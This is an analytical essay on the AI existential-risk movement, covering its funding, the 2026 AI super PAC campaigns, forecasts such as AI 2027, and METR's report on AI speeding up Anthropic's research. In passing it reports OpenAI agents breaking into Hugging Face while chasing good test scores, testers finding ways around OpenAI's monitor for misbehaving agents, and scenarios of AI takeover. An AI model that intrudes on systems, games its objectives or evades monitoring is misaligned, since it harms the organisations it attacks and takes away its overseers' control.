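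The fellows clearly had access, but nobody has shown that they changed a bill. Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow was working on licensing, and said the senator made his own decisions. The evidence about Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, is better. In an email on 19 April 2023, he said he had shared a detailed licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and he asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said this was because the proposal wasn't final. The email shows that someone close to the movement was promoting licensing in Congress almost a month before Sam Altman proposed it there, though Congress didn't enact it.

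### The collapse of FTX

In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund announced it would give away at least $100 million that year. By September it had committed about $160 million, more than all the Open Philanthropy grants in the table, though some of it was for pandemic prevention and other causes. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, a day after the fund's staff resigned.

Besides the grants that the fund never paid, the movement lost the future donations it had expected from Bankman-Fried. He had been worth billions and had promised to give most of it away, so organisations had planned for years of growth. Some also had to return money they had already received. Effective Ventures, the charity behind several effective altruist projects, agreed to repay $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022. Open Philanthropy could not replace the lost money. It temporarily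 paused most new funding commitments for work on the long-term future and became more selective about what it funded.

The damage to the movement's reputation is harder to measure. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison. He had been effective altruism's most famous donor, and opponents could dismiss its other projects by mentioning him, as David Sacks did in 2025. But the extinction statement, the movement's breakthrough, came out less than seven months after the bankruptcy, so the scandal apparently hurt the name "effective altruism" more than the argument about AI risk.

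Bankman-Fried had also tried to put someone from the movement into Congress. In 2022 a super PAC he funded spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a former AI governance researcher at Oxford, in a Democratic primary in Oregon. Flynn campaigned mainly on preventing pandemics and lost heavily. The movement also lost its next big election campaign.

### The 2026 networks

Leading the Future started with the advantage. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million, according to Gage. One arm, Think Big, supports Democrats, and another, American Mission, supports Republicans. Leading the Future copied the cryptocurrency industry's 2024 approach and avoided discussing its own business. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly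 candidates* (2026) reports that its advertisements would cover subjects such as immigration and economic opportunity, even if that meant never mentioning AI.

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, lead Public First, a network that wants stricter AI rules and has an arm for each party. Anthropic gave $40 million in two payments to the network's 501(c)(4), Public First Action. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei personally gave the network $1 million.

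The populist groups mainly attacked candidates. The Guardrails Alliance, which AI company staff and teachers' unions help fund, aims to make the industry's donations "politically toxic". Tomorrow Together's leaders include Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign. These groups often opposed the same candidates as Public First, but they care more about who controls AI than about whether it could escape control.

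### Why the totals disagree

Estimates of what each side spent differ by tens of millions of dollars, mainly because they count different things.

| Side | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $140 million | Money the group said donors had committed |
| | $76.0 million | Money its main committee received by 14 October |
| | $52.2 million | Money its main committee paid out by 14 October, including $47 million to other committees |
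| | At least $54 million | Its spending on the midterms, as the press reported it |
| | $27.9 million | Its network's independent expenditures in federal races by 6 November |
| Public First | More than $63 million | Its spending on the midterms, by its own count |
| Public First, its allies and the populists | $44.4 million | Their independent expenditures in federal races by 6 November |

The figures for 14 October come from Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*, those for 6 November from Gage, and the rest from NDTV Profit. An independent expenditure is money spent urging voters to elect or defeat a particular candidate without coordinating with any campaign. It is the best figure for comparing the two sides because committees must report it to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), but it leaves out much of what a political network does.

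Leading the Future's main committee made no independent expenditures. It passed most of its money to affiliates, which bought the advertisements, so adding the transfers to the advertising would count the same dollars twice. White warns of the same mistake in *Tech Influence Watch*, her tracker of the industry's donations.

The $54 million appears to be roughly the money received minus the money left over. The main committee had received $76 million, and the network ended the campaign with just over $20 million, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms*. About $55 million must therefore have been spent, only half of it on independent expenditures in federal races. The rest probably paid for staff, polling and state elections. For example, the network spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, which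 a count of federal races leaves out. It also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's article. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Some of that money may have paid for the advertisements already counted, so adding it to the total could count it twice.

Public First's gap is at least $19 million, and larger without the populists' share. Its nonprofit can pay for advertisements about AI policy that don't ask anyone to vote for a candidate, and these don't count as independent expenditures. Anthropic's $40 million could pay only for work of this kind, because the company barred its use in federal elections. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*, describes a campaign to win Republicans' support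 for AI safeguards, which might account for most of the gap. Public First's $63 million came without a breakdown, so this is only a plausible explanation.

Both sides also spent on state elections (Chenoweth, 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*). Meta alone planned to put $65 million into its own state-level committees, more than Public First says it spent in total. The federal figures show the safety groups and populists outspending Leading the Future by about 60%, but they are a misleading measure of the whole industry's political spending.

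The post-election filings of 3 December showed that Elon Musk gave $486 million to candidates and committees, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026). That is almost seven times the combined independent expenditures of all the AI groups on both sides. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave another $2.5 million to Donald Trump's super PAC in the final weeks, so Leading the Future wasn't their only way of influencing the election.

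### The Bores primary

The two networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, the New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act. He ran for Congress in a Manhattan district where the Democratic primary effectively decides the winner. Leading the Future tried to defeat him as a warning to other politicians.

By March, Leading the Future had spent $1.95 million on advertisements attacking Bores, while Public First had spent about $600,000 supporting him. Each side said it was winning. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reports that Public First's poll put Bores first with 20%, while Leading the Future's put him third with 11%. A rival candidate's poll also gave Bores 11%. Prediction markets strongly favoured another state legislator, Micah Lasher, though Leading the Future's poll gave him only 6%.

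Lasher won on 23 June with 39% of the vote, and Bores came second. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, puts the spending at $19 million for Bores and $8 million against him. About $15 million of the money for Bores came from Public First, and the rest came from other safety groups. Bores's supporters therefore outspent the industry's network by more than two to one. But the former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg also contributed $10 million in support of Lasher, for reasons unrelated to the fight between the AI companies. Including his money, Lasher's side spent almost as much as Bores's.

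Nobody knows whether Bores would have won without the attacks. Either way, the effect on AI policy was small, because Lasher promised to pursue the same AI rules. In his victory speech, he told "the two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from either.

Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that both networks were partly trying to signal to other politicians. A legislator considering an AI safety bill now knew that it might bring $8 million in attack advertisements, but also $19 million in support. If the attacks were meant to scare Democrats away from the subject, they failed, since dozens of Democrats campaigned against the technology industry and won in November. The attacks may have deterred some legislators from proposing bills, but such decisions leave little evidence.

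Leading the Future won the race, but its involvement hurt its support among donors. OpenAI staff objected so strongly to the group's part in the race that Brockman dropped a second $25 million donation. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, citing the *New York Times*, dates his decision to September. In mid-October Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

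The network also became more cautious. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million. Sledge calculated that just 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and the observers he interviewed thought the groups had realised how unpopular AI was. That may explain Leading the Future's caution, but it explains Public First's less well. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Public First also largely withdrew from general-election races, even though it opposed the industry's agenda. Both groups may have thought their money would have more effect in primaries, where fewer people vote.

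### What the win rates measure

After the election, NDTV Profit reported that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed had won (85%), compared with 10 of Public First's 17 (59%). Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided at the time. Democrats later won one of them, the Senate seat in Mississippi, according to the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal.

Those percentages mostly reflect the kinds of races each group chose. Suppose a group backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and eight who each have a 50% chance. It can expect 42 winners even if its money has no effect, one more than Leading the Future's 41.

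The cryptocurrency network Fairshake claimed 86 wins in 93 races, but White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also favoured likely winners from the start. In March it spent more than $1.2 million on two Texas Republicans with Trump's endorsement, who won their primaries easily, according to Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us*. Public First backed three candidates in Texas, all of whom went to run-offs, and spent $1.62 million on Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who narrowly survived her primary.

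Public First's lower win rate therefore doesn't show that it was less effective, or that it was effective at all. If each of its 17 races had been a coin toss, it would have had almost a one-in-three chance of winning at least 10.

The Democratic wave makes the results even harder to interpret. Democrats gained at least 45 House seats and nine Senate seats. Gage names 13 candidates in her account of where the two networks' money won and lost, leaving aside Leading the Future's safe seats:

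| Network | Democrats elected | Republicans elected |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Public First | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 |

Guessing that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose would have been right for 12 of the 13 candidates. The exception was Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator from Nebraska whom Public First supported, and who won. In Florida's 25th district, the industry network backed Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat, and Public First backed Scott Singer, a Republican. Moskowitz won.

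The populists' perfect record has the same problem. All six of Tomorrow Together's targets lost, as did all five of the Guardrails Alliance's in the general election. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio is on both lists, so the 11 victories involved ten people, nine of them Republicans. The tenth, the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez, lost after the Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million against him. A swing to the Democrats can't explain his loss, but one race is too little evidence to credit the advertisements.

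A better test would compare candidates who received AI money with similar candidates who didn't, adjusting for the national swing. This could still mislead, because groups sometimes send money to candidates who are already in trouble. Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina received up to $4.8 million from committees linked to Leading the Future, much of it in the final weeks as her once-safe seat came under threat. She lost with 46.5% of the vote in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. A simple comparison might suggest that the money hurt her, but it may only have arrived too late.

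Helping a candidate win a seat doesn't guarantee their support on a bill. Donalds came out in favour of state AI regulation after Leading the Future had helped him, and Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the main Democrats it helped, wants federal guardrails. But Leading the Future may not need many loyal members, because blocking a bill is easier than passing one. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, noted that AI regulation can't pass without 60 votes in the Senate. Public First's clearest gain was probably in expertise, since two of the new House members it supported, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, had written AI laws in their states.

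### Data centres on the ballot

In November, voters in ten states also decided 41 local measures on data centres and went against the industry in 40 of them. Almost 20 were in Ohio. The industry's only victory was in Harwood, North Dakota. NDTV Profit instead reports that 43 cities voted to restrict data centres.

These votes are clearer evidence of opinion than the congressional results, because people were voting on the data centres themselves rather than on a candidate with a party and a record. They also came from both conservative and liberal places. But as with Leading the Future's safe seats, the choice of places affects the results. Residents are most likely to get a measure onto the ballot where many people already oppose a project, so the 40 victories don't show how the rest of the country would vote.

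The measures probably affected national politicians more than any super PAC did. Annie Andrews beat Graham after calling her "Data Center Darline". Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would fear being "on the wrong side of voters" more than the industry's money. The existential-risk movement can benefit from that fear without having caused it. Its largest election network, Public First, spent on candidates and national campaigns, while the anger about data centres was mostly local.

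### Money from an AI company

The strongest reason to question Public First's independence is that its largest known donor, Anthropic, builds the kind of AI that the movement fears and competes with the companies whose executives and investors fund Leading the Future. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a report by the watchdog Campaign Legal Center, treats the two networks as parts of one effort by "Big AI" to buy influence. On this view, two groups of companies were arguing over which rules would suit them. By September, the report had counted more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors, including Anthropic.

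Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* found that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million from unnamed donors to super PACs. The money can't have come from the $20 million that Anthropic had given by then, because Anthropic barred the use of that money in federal elections. Public First Action lists accountability and transparency as its top AI policy issue, but it declined to discuss its donors. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who openly gave $500,000, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard".

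Anthropic's ban is a real but limited restriction. If the company pays for a group's staff, polling and policy advertisements, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on candidates.

A better reply from Public First's defenders is that the safety plans, audits and incident reports it asks for would bind Anthropic too. Levine made this argument in 2023, saying rules for frontier models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic more than start-ups, which would be exempt. The burden on Anthropic may be small, however, because it already does much of what these rules require, and they might slow its rivals more. Defenders can also point out that the movement's fears are much older than Anthropic, and that many in the movement want rules that would end Anthropic's main business.

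Those members have far less money. The greater danger is that Anthropic decides which of the movement's beliefs get an expensive campaign, not that it invented them. An AI company is unlikely to give a group that wants to ban superintelligence the $40 million that a group that wants published safety plans can receive. Public First could show its independence by campaigning for a bill that Anthropic opposes.

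The older source of money has a similar conflict of interest. Moskovitz, one of the movement's main donors, promised in 2023 to put any return on his Anthropic investment into philanthropy. If he kept his shares, the company's flotation has made that promise worth much more, and he now has more to give away when Anthropic does well.

Both networks plan to continue into the 2028 elections. In November 2026 the Democratic National Committee voted to bar presidential candidates from its primary debates unless they denounce super PAC and dark-money spending on their behalf, according to WKMS's *As he eyes presidential run, Beshear’s dark money group reports $892K haul* (2026). The party can't stop outside groups from advertising, and Libnanews notes that the rule doesn't cover policy-only advertisements. Anthropic's donations could still pay for those.

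## Forecasts, incidents and credibility

The movement claims that AI will soon become far more capable than people, that very capable systems will do dangerous things nobody intended, and that this will end in human extinction or something close to it. People tend to accept or reject these claims together, although the evidence for them is very uneven. Dated forecasts can test the claim about pace, and incidents and laboratory tests provide evidence about the claim about behaviour, but there is hardly any direct evidence about extinction.

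An impressive model or an alarming hack can confirm much of what the movement predicted and still leave the risk of extinction almost as uncertain as before. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that AI will soon far surpass people, a 90% chance that such systems would then behave dangerously, and a 10% chance that this would end in extinction. Multiplying the three gives an overall estimate of 7.2%. If events made her certain of the first two, her estimate would rise only to 10%, unless they also changed her mind about the third. They might, because faster progress leaves less time to fix mistakes.

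### Forecasts that have come due

| Made | Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Daniel Kokotajlo | AI beats people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 | It did so in late 2022 |
| 2021 | Daniel Kokotajlo | The US restricts chip exports to China in mid-2024 | It did so in late 2022 |
| 2021 | Daniel Kokotajlo | AI-generated propaganda increases | The rise failed to appear |
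| 2022 | Steven Pinker | Larger language models will not become more intelligent | GPT-4 solved problems that GPT-3 could not |
| 2024 | Elon Musk | AI is probably smarter than any single human in 2025 | Mostly false |
| December 2024 | An author of the newsletter Planned Obsolescence | Benchmark scores and AI revenue for 2025 | Scores somewhat lower than forecast, revenue much higher |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | The pace of progress in 2025 | About 65% of the predicted pace |

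The verdicts on Kokotajlo come from Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which says he "got it all right" before listing these exceptions. Its author, Scott Alexander, helped write *AI 2027*, so he is a friendly judge. The verdict on Musk, who had signed the 2023 pause letter, comes from *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of scored forecasts. The author at Planned Obsolescence graded their own forecasts and noted that the errors were the opposite of what most people would expect, since sceptics usually say that AI does well on tests and badly in business.

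People who fear AI have been wrong in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that forecasters in general slightly overestimated benchmark scores in 2025, and that those who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to give the highest forecasts. Epoch adds that people who doubt that benchmarks measure progress towards AGI can expect rapid gains on them and still think AGI is far away. Accurate forecasts of benchmark scores are therefore only weak evidence that a person's AGI forecast is good.

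The table is not a fair sample of either camp. Sceptics seldom make dated predictions, so there is less to score, and Pinker's entry comes from an opponent who was looking for his mistakes.

### Alexander and Pinker

In autumn 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, to a public debate about AI. Pinker declined in an open letter, saying such debates were confrontational and bad for finding the truth. He also gave four arguments against the movement's fears. Alexander replied with his own letter, in which he also called Pinker's public writing on the subject dishonourable.

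Pinker opens by arguing that the movement mistakenly treats intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, and that later models will be more intelligent still. He cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores, so models that are good at one thing are usually good at others. He accepts that today's models are uneven, but expects even their weakest skills to surpass the human level as models continue to improve. He also mentions a spoof paper which argued that no machine could be "bigger"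 than a person because size has many dimensions, even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

Alexander also cites his 2022 disagreement with Pinker over GPT-3, which could not reliably work out how many trophies were on a table after someone added one. Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures, and Pinker guessed that they would not. In 2023 Pinker still doubted that AI would "improve exponentially". Alexander concludes that nobody has a good argument for expecting progress to stop at any particular level, including just below human level.

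Alexander has the stronger case on pace, because the models did what he said they would. But having no reason to expect progress to stop below human level, as he argues, is not a reason to expect superintelligence by a given year. Benchmark scores also don't resolve Pinker's point about experiments. A very intelligent machine designing a weapon or a drug might still have to wait for cells to grow and tests to finish, and the claim about extinction depends heavily on how much that would slow it down.

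### *AI 2027* and its moving dates

*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI agents take over programming and then AI research during 2027, setting off an intelligence explosion. In one ending, AI kills everyone by the mid-2030s to make room for solar panels and data centres, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* ("The end comes later, AI will not destroy the world soon"), which draws on a report in *The Guardian*.

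In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explained that its timeline matched Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, meaning the date by which he thought the events were as likely as not to have happened. Kokotajlo has since said that the authors already expected things to take longer by the time they published. Few readers could have guessed from the title that it was not quite a forecast.

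In February 2026, AI Futures Project graded its own AI 2027 scenario, which many people had dismissed as science fiction. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on measurable quantities at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and the group later gave a figure of about 75%. The error is modest: something the scenario placed 24 months after publication would take about 37 months at 65% of the predicted pace, or 32 months at 75%.

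The overall figure depends on what the graders chose to count. A reply on the blog Second Thoughts points out that they averaged AI companies' revenue, which ran ahead of the forecast, with the companies' slower-growing valuations. One very low score was for how much AI speeds up programmers. The AI Futures Project conceded that it had set its starting figure too high because it had not yet seen a METR study in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

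The group's forecasts for two milestones have since moved a long way, both earlier and later. An "automated coder" exists when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists when the company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without it.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | When |
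|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Fully autonomous coding | 2027, in the scenario |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | May 2031 in the group's model, late 2029 for Kokotajlo |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 for Kokotajlo |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Even odds before 2029 for Kokotajlo |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably during 2027, for all the authors |

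Isshiki (2026) reports in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* ("Will AGI come in 2031 and superintelligence in 2034?") that the December model allowed for power shortages, slow data-centre construction and limited chip supplies. Other people had also lengthened their timelines, and Malcolm Murray, an author of the *International AI Safety Report*, told *The Guardian* that they were realising how uneven AI's abilities were. The AI Futures Project published a correction in January because so many people had read the new dates as a retreat from 2027.

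By April the forecast dates were moving earlier again. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, cited new test results as one reason. The results were for METR's "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kokotajlo now thought this horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He had also reduced the length of task he thought an automated coder would need to handle, from three years of a person's work to one, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model had impressed him. That reduction may have been sensible, but it was based on his judgement rather than a measurement.

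Critics had attacked the time horizon itself. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects that every task can be marked automatically, that few tasks penalise mistakes, and that METR estimated human times from a very small and unrepresentative group. In May 2025, Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* praised the care behind the test problems but rejected the forecasts people drew from them. By August 2026 the forecasters agreed with part of this. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method had "huge weaknesses", since nobody knows what time horizon would amount to full automation, or whether any would. They added estimates based on companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. A flawed measure can still show that AI is improving, but it is much less useful for predicting when AI will reach a given level.

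### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The November forecast depends heavily on a report that METR published on the 5th of that month. Four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks examining how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. They conducted about 15 interviews and saw internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. They concluded that:

- Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.
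- AI's help with research probably caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80% of it.
- Faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause.
- They saw nothing likely to block further progress within 12 months, but were not confident about this.

The main public evidence is an index that Anthropic compiles from benchmark scores. After October 2025 it rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If AI accounts for about 80% of a doubling, it speeds up progress roughly 1.7 times. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They warned that they had published in a hurry and might have made modelling errors.

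According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic staff using its best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. Writing code 12 times faster may not make a researcher 12 times as productive, because they may still have to wait for experiments to finish. In an earlier METR survey, 349 technical workers gave a median estimate of only 1.4 to 2 times, which METR also doubted.

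Outsiders can't check most of this. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic had the right to remove anything from the 100-page report, and that it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR said the public would have to trust its judgement more than is ideal, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) ("Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI").

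People disagree about how far to trust METR. Mother Jones notes that it can work only with companies that give it access, that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies, and that one of the report's authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR takes no payment from the companies, though it accepts free use of their models. Its criticisms of Anthropic are better evidence of its independence than these rules are. In May, METR (2026) found that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its own conclusion. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that in November METR said a later risk report understated the acceleration in AI development.

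METR admits that the measurement has weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to specify and check, so it may exaggerate improvement in messier work. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. The estimate also depends on the unreleased models, and falls to about 1.7 without them. The most serious challenge came from OpenAI, which published richer data on its own research later in November. On a similar measure, it found only a small increase in the pace of progress, although many of its staff were using AI worth tens of thousands of dollars a day.

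The two companies may really differ, or the measure may be too noisy to trust at either. Together the reports make it likely that AI is speeding up AI research, but they don't establish whether the effect is large or self-reinforcing. METR's finding surprised people inside the movement, so it did not simply confirm what they had assumed. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

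### What the Hugging Face attack showed

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which the movement saw as the sort of behaviour it had predicted for years. Mother Jones describes the attack as a prominent example of AI models putting a good test score ahead of what their designers wanted.

Ryan Cooper, a critic, drew a different lesson from the hacks in *AI Safety Needs More Evidence and Less Fruitcake Speculation*, published in the American Prospect (Cooper, 2026). He accepted that they had happened and had frightened rich and influential people, but he found it odd that the discussion then turned almost entirely to future cataclysms. On this view, the hacks are a reason to regulate agents that break into other people's computers.

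Both interpretations fit the facts. The attack is strong evidence that capable agents can do serious harm without a human attacker directing them, a risk critics could once dismiss as hypothetical. It doesn't show that the agents wanted power for its own sake or would have resisted shutdown. OpenAI also failed to contain them, and better security might have prevented the attack without any progress on alignment.

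Whether developers learn from such failures may matter more than what any single failure proves. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes the safety researcher Rohin Shah, who argued in 2019 that AI would probably fail first in ways short of extinction, and that people would then fix the underlying problem. He put the chance of things going well by default at 90%. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that nobody knows how quickly AI will improve or how it will fail, so there may be no useful warning.

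The months after July offer mixed evidence for Shah. OpenAI paused some of its training in August, which suggests that it took the warning seriously. But METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to detect misbehaving agents and had found several new ways around it. OpenAI may therefore be learning from the accident, but not fast enough.

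### Why survival settles little

The movement's argument concerns AI systems far more capable than today's. Critics sometimes call the fear baseless because AI has never come close to wiping anyone out. But nobody has built a superintelligence, so people who think one would kill everyone and people who think it would be harmless both expect humanity to be alive in 2026. Humanity's survival so far is evidence only against people who said that disaster would have happened by now.

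We can learn a little more from an incident, though reasonable people can disagree about how much. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to the theory that superintelligence would be deadly, and thinks an attack like the one in July is twice as likely if the theory is true as if it is false. After the attack, she should raise her estimate to about 18%. If she thinks careless security would have led to the attack either way, she should leave it at 10%.

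Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy are convinced that the risk is real, and they sort sceptics' arguments by the type of mistake they think each one makes. This assumes what the sceptics dispute. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's best point is that people may need to prepare before the danger is visible, just as they buy a fire extinguisher before a fire. That is a good reason to study the problem, but it doesn't show how likely the danger is.

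### What a p(doom) means

Members of the movement often state a "p(doom)", their personal probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, for example, put his at more than 10% within a decade. When a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain, it should rain on about one in ten such days, and anyone can check the record. A p(doom) measures how strongly a person believes something and can't be checked this way, because humanity can go extinct only once.

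Comparing two people's p(doom) figures also requires knowing what they mean by doom, by what date, and on what conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone will die *if* anyone builds superintelligence with current methods. Someone who agrees might still give a p(doom) of 30% because they expect governments to prevent it from being built. Someone who thinks superintelligence will almost certainly be built but is fairly easy to control might give the same figure and want different policies.

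Survey forecasts about AI depend heavily on how the question is worded. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When researchers were asked the similar question of when every *occupation* could be automated, the date moved to 2116. The median estimate for the chance of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment was 5%. It was 10% among those asked about this outcome resulting from humans being unable to control AI, even though that is a narrower event. YouGov's polls of the public contain the same inconsistency.

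Forecasting panels have been more sceptical. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, people with excellent records on questions about politics and economics, gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause extinction by 2100, compared with 3% among AI specialists. The superforecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress, giving only a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. The institute found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on such short-term questions and their estimates of extinction risk.

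Hubinger's figure is higher than the researchers' median and far above the superforecasters', and it covers a much shorter period. Still, it is hard to call the fear a fringe belief, since at least a third of the researchers put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. However, only about 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted responded to the survey. People in the movement also disagree more than its famous figures suggest. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a safety researcher gave Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 about a 6% chance of coming true.

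Cooper thinks such numbers are worthless. After reading the movement's forums and papers, he complained that nearly everything depended on vaguely defined imaginary scenarios to which it was "completely impossible to attach realistic probabilities". He also noticed that whenever AI did something impressive, such as solving an old mathematical problem, people treated all the other predictions as more likely.

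He is right about that last habit, because a mathematical proof supports the claim about pace but is little evidence about extinction. He is also right to demand evidence where it can be had, and METR's redacted report would not satisfy that demand. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, agreed that the debate most urgently needed "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence". But nobody can produce direct evidence of extinction beforehand, and governments have to decide what to do anyway. A government that refuses to act because the probability is unknown is treating it as low. A stated p(doom) is most useful for showing what a person's recommendations depend on, and people who gave one honestly would often give a wide range.

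### Warnings with a deadline

In November 2026, after METR's report, several prominent people began warning of disaster within months. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, says Christiano thought AI might take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause. Kokotajlo wrote that he was "scared, sad, and angry". Mother Jones calls the idea of an overthrow by May an outlier even within the movement, where most people think such extreme dangers are a few years away.

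These warnings put the movement's credibility at risk even if they are well judged. If Christiano meant 10% by "a reasonable chance" and his estimate was exactly right, there would still be a 90% chance that May 2027 would pass quietly, and many people would then remember only that he had been wrong. If five people each gave an independent warning with the same 10% chance of coming true, there would be a 59% chance that none of them did. Vague wording such as "a reasonable chance" adds to the risk, because supporters can claim afterwards that he was never refuted and critics can say that he raised a false alarm.

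The movement has faced a similar setback before. When *AI 2027* lengthened its timelines, Antena 3 ran a headline announcing that the end would come later, as if a prophecy had been withdrawn. A few months earlier, the White House had declared the doomers wrong. The movement regained its standing within a year, so a missed date need not do permanent damage. But it recovered only after AI agents broke into real organisations, and it can't count on events to restore its standing again.

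Some of the movement's members worry about this. Mowshowitz thinks it is clearly a mistake to rule out superintelligence in 2027, but he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year at under 50% and fears that some people are treating the possibility as the expected outcome. He advises them to make plans that would still work if 2027 passed without one. Later that month, he wrote that such systems might or might not arrive within a year.

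Keeping quiet would have drawbacks too. Someone who sincerely sees a 10% chance of mass death within a year would be behaving very strangely if they hid it to protect their reputation. They can protect it better by stating the probability and also forecasting smaller events that can be checked sooner. Lifland and colleagues have done some of this, and they publish their mistakes. However, their latest forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If companies do slow down and nothing terrible follows, advocates will credit the slowdown, critics will say there was never any danger, and neither will be able to prove it. The forecast will have been wrong if companies don't slow down and still depend on human researchers at the end of 2027.
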